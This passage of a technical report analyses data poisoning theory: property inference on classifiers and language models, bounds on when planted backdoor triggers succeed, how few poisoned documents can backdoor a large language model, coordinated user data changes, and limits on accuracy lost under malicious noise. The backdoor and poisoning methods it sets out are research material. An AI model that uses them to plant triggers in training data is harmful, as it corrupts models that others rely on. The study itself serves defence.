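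On the same gender task, SNAP scored 91% and the 2021 attack scored 57%, but SNAP used confidence scores while the older attack had only labels. The comparison is fairer when both attacks have only labels, where SNAP scored 98% and the older attack 70% at 4.5% poison. But Chaudhari and colleagues chose the amount of poison using SNAP's own theory and let SNAP poison a subgroup, so this comparison still favours their attack. SNAP has a clearer advantage in speed, taking 13.6 seconds compared with 768 for the older attack.

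### Property inference on language models

Research on property inference has since moved to language models. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark called PropInfer. They fine-tuned (further trained) existing language models on conversations between patients and doctors, then estimated what share of the patients were women. They did not poison the data or claim that the models were near-optimal.

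The simplest attack has the model generate conversations and counts how many involve a woman. A second attack, which requires similar data and shadow models, estimates the share of women from how often the model uses words that suggest the patient's sex, such as "her" or "ovaries". The results depended on the form of fine-tuning. In chat-completion mode, the model learns to predict the whole conversation, including the patient's part. For Llama-1, the counting attack's average error in this mode was about 2 to 3 percentage points when the true share was 30%, 50% or 70%. In question-answering mode, the model learns only to predict the doctor's answer to a given question, and the average errors at those shares were 37, 15 and 1 points. The word-frequency attack did better overall in this mode, with errors of 7 to 11 points.

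The pattern of errors in question-answering mode suggests that the generated patients barely reflected the fine-tuning data. When the true share of women was 30%, the error was 37 points, so the estimate must have been about 67%. That is close to the 64% that Llama-1 generated before fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues also suspect that what the model learned in its original training dominates here.

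The attack on classifiers needs poison because a classifier learns label probabilities, which depend on the share of women only when the training data is poisoned. A language model in chat-completion mode can be attacked without poison because it learns the distribution of the conversations themselves, which includes that share. If such a model's probability for every kind of conversation were within ε of its frequency in training, the share of women it generated would also be within ε of the true share (own observation). A near-optimality guarantee of this kind would therefore imply a leak even without poisoning, but Huang and colleagues neither state nor need such a guarantee.

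Low errors on rare properties can overstate what an attack learns. Mental disorders came up in 5.1% of the conversations. For Pythia in chat-completion mode, the attack's average error was 1.88 points, compared with 1.84 for the untuned model, so the attack did no better than a model that had never seen the data. For Llama-3, fine-tuning reduced the error from 3.45 to 0.63 points, so the attack did recover information there.

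A year later, *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) used the same two attacks to test whether alignment training protects against them, again without poison. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) combines poison with a language model, but to extract a single secret, such as a Social Security number, rather than the share of the data with some property. By analogy with classifiers, poison could matter most in question-answering mode. An adversary might add conversations that link a particular kind of answer to female patients, and the strength of that link would depend on how many genuine female patients the data contained. Neither property inference paper tested this.

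## Applying the argument to planted triggers and coordinated users

Planting a trigger is simpler than the property inference attack, which depends on inputs whose labels are uncertain. A trigger is a pattern in the input, such as an unusual word in an email, that an adversary has tied to a chosen label by poisoning the training data. Anyone who later adds the pattern to an input gets that label. Security researchers call this a backdoor attack, and the excess-risk identity gives a short proof of when it must succeed.

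### The trigger bound

Suppose a share p of the training data consists of inputs that contain the trigger, all with the chosen label, and no clean example contains it. Write T for the distribution of the adversary's inputs. In the training mixture, every trigger input has the chosen label with certainty. By the identity, a model that gives some other label on a fraction φ of trigger inputs therefore has an excess risk of at least p·φ. For a near-optimal learner, φ is then at most ε(n)/p with probability at least 1 − δ(n). The model gives the chosen label on at least

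1 − ε(n)/p

of the inputs drawn from T (own derivation). With ε(n) = 0.001 and p = 0.01, the trigger works on at least 90% of them. If ε(n) is p or more, the bound guarantees nothing.

The condition ε(n) < p is much weaker than the one for property inference. The adversary doesn't have to find a band of uncertain inputs, estimate their label probabilities or query the model. The identity assumes two labels, but the bound holds for any number, because every label except the chosen one is wrong on every trigger input in the mixture.

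The 90% is an average over T. If the adversary puts the trigger in emails of all kinds and 8% of them are invoices, the trigger could fail on every invoice without violating the bound. An adversary who cares only about invoices would do better to put all the poison in invoices. The bound also doesn't cover a trigger that is used differently than it was in training, such as a word the adversary always placed in an email's first line but later puts in the last.

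### Triggers that clean data already contains

Now suppose a share t of clean records contains the trigger, and that these records are distributed over inputs in the same way as the poison. This is the setting of the property inference attack, with the trigger as the property. Take label 1 as the chosen label, and let c be the highest clean signed certainty among trigger inputs, so that c = 1 if some of them always have label 0. Failing to give label 1 on a fraction φ of trigger inputs now costs at least φ·(p − (1 − p)·t·c), so the guaranteed success becomes

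1 − ε(n) / (p − (1 − p)·t·c),

provided the denominator is positive (own derivation). The table uses p = 0.01, ε(n) = 0.001 and the worst case, c = 1.

| Share of clean records with the trigger | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2% | 87.5% |
| 0.5% | 80% |
| 0.8% | 52% |
| 0.9% | 8% |

Above 1.01%, the clean records containing the trigger outnumber the poisoned ones, so if those clean records all have label 0, the Bayes classifier of the mixture predicts label 0. If their labels are evenly split, the clean records cancel out, so c is zero and the guarantee stays at 90% however common the trigger is (own calculations). A common word is therefore a poor trigger only if it already predicts a label other than the one the attacker wants.

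With images or other numerical inputs, triggered inputs may overlap only partly with clean data. Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*. In their setup, the adversary adds the same fixed vector to every poisoned input. They bound the poisoned model's risk at a finite sample size, separately for clean and triggered inputs. The attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, the size and direction of the vector, and the spread of the clean data. The most effective direction is the one in which clean data varies least.

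How large a trigger must be depends on the direction in which it shifts inputs, as a small example shows (own calculation). Suppose clean inputs follow a bell curve in the trigger's direction and always have label 0, and 1% of the training data is poison with label 1. If the trigger shifts inputs by three standard deviations, the Bayes classifier of the mixture gives label 1 to only 49% of triggered inputs, because the rest still look like clean data. A shift of five standard deviations raises this to 94%. In a direction where clean data varies a tenth as much, a shift one tenth the size has the same effect and may be too small for a person to notice.

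Wang and colleagues' risk bounds and the trigger bound both follow from writing risk on the mixture as a weighted average of risk on clean data and risk on poison, with weights 1 − p and p. If the two kinds of input don't overlap, an excess risk of ε on the mixture means an excess risk of at most ε/p on the poison. Overlap adds a term to this bound. Wang and colleagues contribute an account of that term for continuous inputs, where the trigger is rarely completely absent from clean data.

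### How many poisoned examples are needed

If the adversary supplies k of the n training examples, then p = k/n and the trigger bound becomes 1 − n·ε(n)/k. At a fast rate, ε(n) = c/n, the bound is 1 − c/k, so 10c poisoned examples guarantee 90% success in a dataset of any size. At the slow rate, ε(n) = c/√n, the bound is 1 − c·√n/k, so k has to grow like √n to keep the same guarantee, although the share k/n still falls.

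The table shows this for a class of 1,000 rules, 90% success and δ = 0.05 (own calculation from the finite-class bounds given earlier).

| Training examples n | Poison needed at the fast rate | Poison needed at the slow rate | Share at the slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 3,300 | 65% |
| 1 million | 100 | 46,000 | 4.6% |
| 1 billion | 100 | 1.5 million | 0.15% |

If some rule in the class makes no mistakes on the mixture, as the fast rate requires here, a direct argument gives the same number without using n. A rule that fails on 10% of trigger inputs fits all k independent poisoned examples with probability 0.9^k. For k = 100 and 1,000 rules, the probability that any such rule fits all the poisoned examples is at most 0.027, so a learner that makes no training errors has almost certainly learned the trigger (own calculation).

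The fast rate can hold even with some label noise. A trigger that is absent from clean data only adds inputs with certainty 1, so it doesn't reduce the lowest certainty in the mixture. The rate under Massart's condition therefore stays the same if the class can represent the new Bayes classifier (own observation).

The calculation with p = k/n needs a guarantee that is uniform over training mixtures, because p shrinks as n grows and each sample size therefore has a different mixture. For example, a learner could take a majority vote for each combination of features but ignore the trigger until the training data contains at least √n examples of it (own example). For any fixed share p, this learner follows the trigger once n exceeds about 1/p², so its excess risk tends to zero on every mixture. But with 250 poisoned examples, it ignores the trigger in every dataset of more than 62,500 examples.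 Ignoring fewer than √n examples adds less than 1/√n to its excess risk, so it also has a uniform guarantee at the slow rate. A slow-rate guarantee alone therefore cannot prove that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough.

If the learner takes a plain majority vote and no clean record has the trigger's combination of features, one poisoned example decides the label for that combination, however noisy the labels are elsewhere. So the slow rate also doesn't prove that a constant number of poisoned examples is too few.

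### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, explain this in terms of the class of rules instead of the learner's excess risk. They start with a rule that is good on clean data and consider regions of inputs where clean data never falls. The memorisation capacity is the largest number of these regions that the class can label in every possible way without changing any prediction on clean data. If the capacity is at least one, a backdoor attack exists. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), summarising this result in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, note that the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned points.

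Suppose a linear spam filter has a weight for each of 10,000 words, and 50 of those words never occur in the clean emails. Those 50 weights don't affect clean predictions, so the class can use each one to store a separate trigger, as long as the trigger word occurs often enough in an email to outweigh the other words (own example). Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, likewise describe linear models with surplus parameters as having more capacity and being easier to attack. By contrast, threshold rules on an interval that clean data fills completely have a capacity of zero because, as in the earlier threshold example, they cannot change one label without changing others.

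For a planted trigger to work, the class must be able to represent it, and the learner must choose a rule that does. A class with no capacity usually has approximation error on the poisoned mixture, so a guarantee with ε(n) below p is unlikely to cover that mixture. When the class has plenty of capacity, Manoj and Blum show that the learner chooses such a rule if it fits its training data, while the trigger bound relies on low excess risk. For a large neural network, it is much easier to check that the learner fits its training data, because training error is observable and excess risk is not.

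### Near-constant counts in language models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) tested how the amount of poisoned data an attack needs changes with model and dataset size. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In their main experiment, each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a short trigger phrase and then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trigger made the trained model produce gibberish.

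About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack was not reliable with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents were about 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning of existing models. They caution that the pattern may not hold for much larger models or for behaviour more complex than producing gibberish.

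At a fast rate, the trigger bound does give a near-constant count, but no one has shown that these models meet the guarantee, and there are good reasons to doubt that it explains the result. One is that the guarantee concerns the risk of a wrong label, and random tokens have no right label to learn. Even an ideal model would almost always guess the next token wrong, so ignoring the trigger would add almost nothing to that risk.

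Log loss, which language models are trained to minimise, suits the case better. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Excess log loss is also an average of terms that are never negative, so the same division applies: on triggered text it is at most the overall excess divided by the poison's share of the tokens (own derivation). But with a share of 1.6 per million, an overall excess of 0.01 would allow an excess of about 6,000 on triggered text, which is too large a bound to rule out any behaviour there. The losses of smaller and larger models differ by far more than a few millionths, so at least the smaller models cannot be as close to optimal as the proof requires.

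The usual uniform guarantee even predicts the wrong pattern. At a rate of d/n, the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the VC dimension d, which grows with the size of the network. Souly and colleagues increased the data roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so d/n stayed about the same. By the guarantee, an attacker would then need a constant share of poison, and over 20 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest (own observation). Memorisation is a more plausible explanation. If a model can change its behaviour after a rare phrase without changing its other behaviour, how often the phrase appears in training matters more than the amount of other text.

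### Coordinated users

Ordinary users, not just attackers, can alter the training data. Hardt and colleagues study algorithmic collective action, in which users of a platform coordinate changes to their own data to influence the platform's model. For example, freelancers might all add the same inconspicuous mark to their résumés so that the model learns to associate it with a sought-after skill. The collective makes up a fraction p of the users (α in their notation, where p means something else). If its members are a random sample of the population, the platform trains on the same kind of mixture as before.

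Each member changes an input x to g(x), which adds the mark, and switches the label to a target label. The collective's success is the probability that the trained model gives the target label to g(x) for a fresh x from the clean distribution. Two quantities describe the resistance in the clean data. One is ξ, the probability that a clean input already has the form g(x). The other is Δ, the largest lead that any other label has over the target label at such an input. If the classifier is exactly Bayes-optimal on the mixture, Hardt and colleagues' lower bound, as Gauthier and colleagues restate it, is

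success ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/p)·ξ·Δ.

With p = 1%, ξ = 0.1% and Δ = 1, the bound guarantees a success rate of at least 90.1% (own calculation). It allows for the worst case, in which the clean marked inputs are concentrated where they most reduce the collective's success. If they were spread in the same way as the collective's inputs, the collective would outnumber them everywhere and succeed on every marked input. Gauthier and colleagues tighten the bound by checking each marked input separately and counting those where the collective outweighs the lead of the competing labels. Their guarantee rises in steps because a growing collective overcomes that lead on one input after another.

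Some users can edit their inputs but not their labels. They can still add the mark whenever their label is the target label. Members with other labels then contribute nothing, so the bound depends on b, the lowest probability of the target label across inputs. For a mark that never occurs in clean data, the trigger bound becomes 1 − ε(n)/(p·b) (own derivation).

Hardt and colleagues tested both strategies on nearly 30,000 freelancers' résumés. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten IT skills a résumé shows. The mark was an otherwise unused dash after every 20 words. When members could also change labels, the collective controlled the model's output with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. Without label changes, the collective needed about 10% of the résumés in the target class to get the target skill into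 the model's predictions, and the skill did not reliably become the top prediction. This second strategy worked much better when the researchers randomised some of the training labels, which fits the bound because random labels raise b.

Longer training also increased success, and Hardt and colleagues take this as a sign that collectives gain power as the model approaches optimality. The evidence is indirect, because a model that trains longer also sees the marked résumés more often. The trained model got about 97% of individual skill labels right, so its excess risk for a given skill could be up to a few percent, while the trigger bound would require it to be less than 0.5% (own comparison).

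### Total variation and excess risk

Hardt and colleagues assume only that the platform's classifier is ε-optimal. In their original definition, this means it is the Bayes classifier of some distribution within total variation distance ε of the one the platform observes. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The definition applies to a single classifier and includes neither a sample size nor a failure probability, so a separate argument has to show that a learner produces such a classifier.

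For two labels, the definition is almost the same as a limit on excess risk. Suppose a classifier picks the less probable label at some inputs. Moving half of the more probable label's lead to the other label at each of these inputs creates ties, which make the classifier optimal. This moves the distribution by half the excess risk, and no smaller change would make the classifier optimal. So a classifier is optimal for some distribution within ε exactly when its excess risk is at most 2ε, if ties can go either way (own derivation). For a trigger that is absent from clean data, the trigger bound then guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − 2ε/p.

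The original theorem had a stronger bound, which subtracted only ε/(1 − ε) from the bound for an optimal classifier, whatever the size of the collective. For ε = 0.001 and a collective with 0.1% of the data whose mark never occurs elsewhere, the theorem would guarantee a success of 99.9%. But changing just over half of the collective's labels moves the distribution by only about 0.0005, and a classifier that ignores the mark is optimal for the resulting distribution. The collective's success can then be zero (own counterexample).

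Gauthier and colleagues report in an appendix that the original proof had a problem when ε is above zero, and they compare their bounds with the original ones only at ε = 0. Hardt and colleagues revised their paper in August 2024 to correct how the analysis depends on ε. The new definition applies the distance at each input separately, so the label probabilities given any marked input may differ by at most ε from those in the observed data.

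This assumption is much stronger because it requires the classifier to choose the most probable label wherever that label leads by more than 2ε, however rare the input. A learner can meet a limit on excess risk and still get rare inputs wrong, which is why the trigger bound compares ε with p. Under the revised definition, a mark that never occurs in clean data succeeds every time for any ε below one half, even if the collective is one user in a billion (own observation). Most of the conclusion is already built into the assumption, and low average error is not enough to show that a classifier satisfies it.

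The constants have needed correction too. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the revised bound as

success ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/p)·ξ·((1 − ε)Δ + ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Working backwards, this corresponds to a classifier that predicts the most likely label whenever its lead in probability exceeds ε/(1 − ε). Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, point out that total variation alone does not generally justify that threshold and that the safe one is 2ε. The difference can invalidate the bound. Suppose p = 1%, ε = 0.1, and a single marked input makes up 5.05% of clean data, with its labels evenly split. The formula gives a guaranteed success of 37.5%. But the target label has a probability of about 58% at that input in the mixture, and a shift of ε can lower this to 48%, so success can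 be zero (own calculation).

*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, an earlier workshop paper by Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), has Δ + 2ε instead of (1 − ε)Δ + ε, and Δ + 2ε agrees with the safe threshold. In the 2026 paper, they instead assume that the classifier is optimal for a mixture of the observed data, with weight 1 − ε, and an arbitrary distribution, with weight ε. Under that assumption, ε/(1 − ε) is correct.

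### Guarantees from a collective's own data

The collective may not know ξ or Δ. Gauthier and colleagues therefore derived a lower bound that it can compute from its members' data before anyone changes anything. Write T(x) for the share of the collective's edited records at a marked input x, and lead(x) for the frequency of the strongest competing label at x in the members' original data minus that of the target label. With n users in total, the bound counts the members' edited records for which

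p·(T(x) − 2R₁) − (1 − p)·(lead(x) + 2R₁ + 2R₀) > ε/(1 − ε).

R₁ and R₀ come from Hoeffding's inequality and allow for sampling error among the pn members and the (1 − p)n other users, respectively. Two smaller allowances are then subtracted from the total. The near-optimality assumption here applies to how the classifier fits its training data, not to a wider population.

They tested the bound on synthetic data about cars, with a million users and four ratings from "poor" to "excellent". The collective wanted the model to rate one kind of SUV as poor. According to the bound, it needed about 10% of the users, but just under 5% was enough in the simulation. Most of the gap comes from the bound's allowances for sampling error. Based on the published label counts, a collective with perfect knowledge would need about 3.9% of users for four of the five countries of manufacture and 2% for the fifth.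 For a typical country, "excellent" leads "poor" by 0.56% of all records, but with 100,000 members in the collective, the allowances add 1.6 percentage points to that lead (own calculations, assuming the countries are equally common among other cars).

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that larger platforms may be more exposed, because the same share p makes a bigger collective, which has more data and can prove more. Their conclusion concerns what the collective can know in advance, but the share at which an optimal classifier changes its prediction does not depend on the platform's size.

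The experiments set ε to zero, and the bound weakens quickly above that because the condition has to hold at every marked input separately. If p is 5% and there are 1,000 equally common marked inputs, each makes up 0.005% of the data, so the safe threshold requires ε below 0.000025. For a mark that is absent from clean data, an argument from excess risk instead gives 90% success at ε = 0.0025, a hundred times that limit (own calculation).

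### Several collectives and imperfect coordination

When several collectives act at once, their goals matter as much as their sizes. Battiloro and colleagues (2026) extend the finite-sample bound to any number of collectives and work out the case where all are the same size. Collectives that plant the same label on the same inputs count as one large collective. If they use unrelated marks, each counts only at its own size. If they plant different labels on the same inputs, none has a guarantee if the other users don't favour its label.

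The trigger bound gives a similar result when the groups differ in size. If one group ties a mark to label 1 in a share p₁ of the data and another ties the same mark to label 0 in a smaller share p₂, ignoring the first group raises the learner's error by only p₁ − p₂. With shares of 1% and 0.5% and ε(n) = 0.001, the smaller group lowers the larger group's guaranteed success from 90% to 80% (own calculation).

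Battiloro and colleagues also checked the bound on classifiers trained on edited data, both synthetic and from the US census. They set ε to zero and compared the bound with the success they measured in 30 configurations for each dataset. With gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, success never fell below the bound. With logistic regression, it fell below in two of the synthetic configurations. The researchers attribute this to the linear model's inability to represent the pattern in the edited data, which meant that the assumption of near-optimality failed. The bound guaranteed nothing in 8 of the synthetic and 9 of the census configurations, so fewer than 30 configurations per dataset could test it.

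Members of a single collective can also make mistakes. Karan and colleagues treat data from these members as coming from a second group. They repeated the résumé experiment with members who used the wrong character or put it in the wrong place. In some versions, the labels were also wrong. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A collective with 0.25% of the data and 10% noise did better than one with 0.5% of the data and 40% noise.

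The larger collective in that comparison still had more members who followed the instructions (0.3% of the data, compared with 0.225%), so its noisy members must have done harm. If noisy members use the right mark with the same wrong label, they cancel out correct ones. The net share is then 0.3% − 0.2% = 0.1% for the larger collective and 0.225% − 0.025% = 0.2% for the smaller one, which would explain why the smaller one did better (own calculation).

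## How far the guarantee limits lost accuracy

A near-optimal learner follows the poisoned data only where it outweighs the clean data, or nearly does. An adversary who controls a small share of the data can outweigh only a small part of the clean data, so the guarantee that proves an attack works also limits how much accuracy the model loses on clean data. Figures without a named source were calculated for this report.

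### The bound on clean risk

Let h be a model with excess risk at most ε on the training mixture D̃ = (1 − p)·D + p·D_A, and let h* be the Bayes classifier for the clean distribution D. No classifier beats the Bayes risk of the mixture, and that includes h*, so

Risk(h, D̃) ≤ Risk(h*, D̃) + ε.

Both risks are weighted averages of a clean part and a poisoned part. Moving the poisoned parts to the right gives

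(1 − p)·[Risk(h, D) − Bayes(D)] ≤ p·[Risk(h*, D_A) − Risk(h, D_A)] + ε.

The bracket on the right is at most 1, which leaves a clean excess risk of at most

(p + ε)/(1 − p)

The bound is about 0.122 when p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and about 0.011 when p = 0.01 and ε = 0.001 (own derivation). If a learner meets Definition 6 on the mixture, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ(n), whatever examples the adversary submits.

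An adversary can reach this limit. Suppose the input fully determines the label in clean data, and the adversary supplies 10% of the data. The adversary copies inputs that make up 12.2% of clean data and reverses their labels. Clean examples at those inputs then make up 11% of the mixture, and poisoned examples make up 10%. A model that predicts the reversed labels there has an excess risk of only 0.01 on the mixture but 0.122 on clean data.

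The protection also needs weaker assumptions than the attacks do. The derivation still works if h* is the best clean rule in some class and the learner is only within ε of the best rule in that class on the mixture. An agnostic guarantee is therefore enough, even if the class cannot represent the pattern in the poisoned data (own observation). For example, the upper bound given earlier for ERM with VC dimension 10 is 0.034 at a million examples. With 1% poison, the learner's error on clean data is then at most about 0.044 above that of the best rule in the class. The trigger bound does not apply in this example, because it needs ε(n) to be below p, which is 0.01.

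### Small losses alongside a trigger or a leak

The bound on clean risk applies to an average over clean inputs, which don't include inputs with a new trigger. In the earlier example with p = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the trigger works on at least 90% of the adversary's inputs. Because clean inputs and trigger inputs don't overlap there, the clean excess risk is at most ε/(1 − p), or about 0.00101. A test on clean data would show at most about a tenth of a percentage point of lost accuracy.

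A property leak reduces clean accuracy somewhat, because the adversary has to change labels at inputs that occur in clean data. But those labels are uncertain, so each change adds little to the loss. In the worked example with p = 0.1 and shares of 0.3 and 0.7, a fifth of the records with the property lie in the band. If all other labels are certain, a Bayes-optimal learner gives the whole band the less probable clean label in the low-share world, which adds about 0.016 to its clean risk. In the high-share world it loses no accuracy. The adversary can tell the two worlds apart, although the loss is far below the general limit of 0.111.

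The average can also hide a complete failure on a small group. If a group makes up 1% of clean records and all its labels are certain, an adversary with 1% of the training data can add slightly more mislabeled records of that group than there are clean ones. A Bayes-optimal learner then mislabels every member of the group, and its overall accuracy falls by one percentage point.

### Malicious and nasty noise

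To find out whether some other learner would lose less accuracy, theorists since 1985 have studied what error a learner can guarantee when an adversary corrupts a share of its data. They write η for this share, which is p here. They usually assume the realizable case, in which error on clean data equals excess risk.

In Valiant's malicious noise model, each example is clean with probability 1 − p, and otherwise the adversary can replace it with anything. In the nasty noise model, the adversary instead sees the whole clean sample and chooses which examples to corrupt, about pn of the n. The training mixture is a case of malicious noise in which the adversary draws its examples independently from a fixed distribution.

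For learners that output a deterministic model, the lowest error anyone can guarantee is about p/(1 − p) under malicious noise and 2p under nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues credit these limits to Kearns and Li (1993) and to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002). With enough data, ERM comes arbitrarily close to both limits.

The limit of 2p comes from a case where two hypotheses agree everywhere except at one input, which makes up a fraction 2p of clean data. The adversary flips the labels on half of that input's examples. The labels there are then evenly split whichever hypothesis is true, so the learner gets the same data in both cases. A deterministic model has to predict one label for that input, and if the other hypothesis is true, its error is 2p. More data does not help unless some of it is known to be clean.

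Under malicious noise the adversary cannot choose to remove correct examples of that input, so it has to match all that remain. If the input makes up p/(1 − p) of clean data, its clean examples make up a share p of the training data, and the adversary's own share, also p, is just enough to match them. The unavoidable error is then p/(1 − p), which is also the bound on clean risk when ε is zero. So in the worst case a near-optimal learner loses no more overall accuracy than every learner with a deterministic model must risk losing.

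Neither argument requires the adversary to look at the sample. Nasty noise has the higher limit because the adversary can remove well-chosen clean examples and add bad ones, so each corrupted example counts twice. An adversary can do the same without seeing the sample if it can replace the clean distribution with any distribution within total variation distance p. Definition 6 also applies to the replacement distribution, and each classifier's risk differs by at most p between the two distributions, so a near-optimal learner's clean excess risk is at most 2p + ε (own derivation).

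### Randomised models

A model can do better at the contested input by tossing a coin, because it is then wrong only half the time under either hypothesis. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, by Guy Blanc (2026), works out the lowest error that models that answer at random can guarantee.

| Type of noise | Deterministic model | Randomised model | Values at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | p/(1 − p) | ½·p/(1 − p) | 0.111 and 0.056 |
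| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2p | 3p/2 | 0.20 and 0.15 |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2p | p | 0.20 and 0.10 |
| Changes to labels only | 2p | p | 0.20 and 0.10 |

Each figure leaves out a term that shrinks as the sample grows. Under malicious noise, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed in 1999 that a learner could get down to six sevenths of p/(1 − p) with a sample size proportional to the VC dimension d, and they asked whether one half was possible. Blanc's learner achieves one half with on the order of d/ε² examples. Its model chooses at random among majority votes, each taken over up to seven rules from the class.

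Coin tosses alone don't reduce the accuracy loss from nasty noise to p, because the adversary can also hide a common input. In Blanc's construction, two inputs each make up about a fraction p of the clean data, and many others are rare. The adversary removes nearly all examples of one common input and reverses the labels of the few that remain, so that it looks like any other rare input. It replaces the removed examples with ones that split the other common input's labels evenly. Nothing in the sample shows that the hidden input's labels are wrong, so the learner loses p of accuracy there. It can only guess on the other common input, which loses another p/2. A learner given the input distribution can detect that a common input has nearly vanished. This adversary doesn't need to see the sample either.

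The two limits for nasty noise also follow from those for malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues convert a learner with error e under malicious noise into one with error of about e(1 − p) + p under nasty noise. Substituting the malicious-noise limits for e, p/(1 − p) and half of that, gives 2p and 3p/2. The added p covers the case where the model is wrong on every clean example the adversary removed.

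The advantage of randomised models comes entirely from single inputs that make up a sizeable part of the data. If there are no such inputs, Blanc shows that fixing the random answers in advance gives a deterministic model with about the same error. The limit of 2p therefore applies more to tables with a few yes/no features than to photographs or long texts.

Getting below p/(1 − p) can mean giving up some accuracy on the training mixture. Suppose 10% of the training examples are one input with label 1, 15% are the same input with label 0, and the rest are clean. The Bayes classifier of the mixture always predicts 0 on this input. If the examples with label 0 are the poison, p is 0.15 and the classifier's clean risk is 0.1/0.85 ≈ 0.118, above the randomised limit of 0.088. To stay within that limit, a model has to predict 1 on this input at least a quarter of the time, which gives it an excess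 risk of at least 0.0125 on the mixture. A learner with ε(n) below 0.0125 on this mixture therefore cannot stay within the limit.

### Adversaries who see the sample

Definition 6 stops applying once someone alters a sample after seeing it, because the examples are no longer independent draws. The definition allows a learner to fail on some samples that are rare under independent draws, but an adversary can produce one of them on purpose.

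For example, a good learner for a problem with a million possible inputs could be changed to reverse all its predictions whenever its 5,000 training inputs are all different (own example). Under any distribution on those inputs, the probability that independent draws contain no repeats is at most about 4 in a million, so the change adds almost nothing to δ(n). If the inputs are equally likely, a typical clean sample contains about a dozen repeats. An adversary who sees the sample can replace these repeats, about 0.25% of the data, with different, correctly labeled inputs that are not already in the sample. The model is then wrong on almost every input, although the bound on clean risk would put the damage from so little poison at about a quarter of a percentage point plus ε.

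ERM does not have this weakness. Suppose the clean sample is large enough that every rule's training error is within ε/2 of its risk. Changing a share p of the examples changes each rule's training error by at most p, so the rule ERM picks has risk at most 2p + ε above the lowest in the class (own derivation). This bound holds whatever the adversary knew, because the argument depends only on the sample before corruption and the number of changes.

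For other learners, training on a random part of a much larger sample restores the protection, as described earlier. Blanc and Valiant show that some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Their example is estimating how many of M possible values have nonzero probability, when those values are all equally likely. This takes roughly √M draws if the adversary deletes examples without seeing the sample, but roughly M if it sees the sample first. With only √M draws, the main evidence is how often values repeat, and an adversary that sees the repeats can delete them.

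The limits in the table ignore computing time, and restricting it can widen the gap between malicious and nasty noise. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Blanc and colleagues construct problems with a known input distribution where fast algorithms can tolerate malicious noise at some rate but fail under nasty noise at a small fraction of that rate.

### The concentration-of-measure attack

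In the attack of Mahloujifar and colleagues, the adversary sees the whole sample and then swaps in correctly labelled examples. The attack works against any deterministic learner, including ERM. The proof assumes that the clean examples are independent, that a fixed rule determines their labels and that the adversary knows the learner.

Choose a level of risk, and let δ be the probability that the learner exceeds it when trained on clean data. The training sets on which this happens form a set with probability δ. Concentration of measure is the fact that, when a sample consists of many independent parts, nearly all samples lie close to any set that is not extremely improbable. In this case, all but a fraction γ of samples are within

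√(n·ln(1/(δγ)))

replacements of a training set on which the learner fails. The adversary makes those replacements, and the learner's chance of success falls to γ or less.

For n = 5,000 and δ = γ = 0.05, the budget is about 173 examples, or 3.5% of the data. For a million examples, it is about 2,450, or 0.24%. If the budget limits only the average number of replacements, an average of √(n·ln(1/δ)/2) is enough to make failure certain, or about 87 at n = 5,000.

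The proof never uses the learner's ability to adapt to its data. The poisoned sample could have arisen by bad luck, and all its labels are correct. The attack needs a smaller budget against a worse learner, one with a larger δ, whereas the trigger bound becomes stronger as ε(n) shrinks. A learner that ignores its data and always outputs a good rule is immune, because it has no failures for the attacker to find.

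This attack has to poison a larger share of the data when the learner is very reliable. With 1,000 rules to choose from, one of them perfect, a learner that makes no training errors exceeds a risk of 1% with probability at most 1,000 × 0.99ⁿ. This bound falls exponentially with n, so the formula has the attacker poison about 10% of the data at any large sample size. The claim that a vanishing share is enough holds only if δ shrinks more slowly than exponentially.

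An attack can make failure almost certain without making the error large. For ERM, the earlier argument still limits the clean risk to 2p + ε above that of the best rule, and at 173 replacements 2p is about 7 percentage points. The attack can push the risk past a chosen level near what the learner normally achieves, but it can't make the model useless. This limit doesn't protect individual inputs. If the model has a 5% chance of mislabelling a particular input after clean training, the same 173 replacements raise that chance to at least 95%.

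The restriction to deterministic learners also matters. For a randomised learner, the attack by Mahloujifar and colleagues can still make a bad event likely if the event is defined in terms of the training data or the distribution of models the learner would output. They don't claim this for events that depend on the particular model a run produces.

### Attacks on a single test input

In instance-targeted poisoning, the adversary knows which example the model will be tested on and corrupts the training data to make the model fail on it. For instance, a loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's records cares only about the decision on their own loan. The error in this setting is the share of test examples on which such an adversary succeeds when it can corrupt the training data separately for each one. The bound on clean risk doesn't apply, because it is for a test example that is independent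 of the training data, and here the training data depends on the test example.

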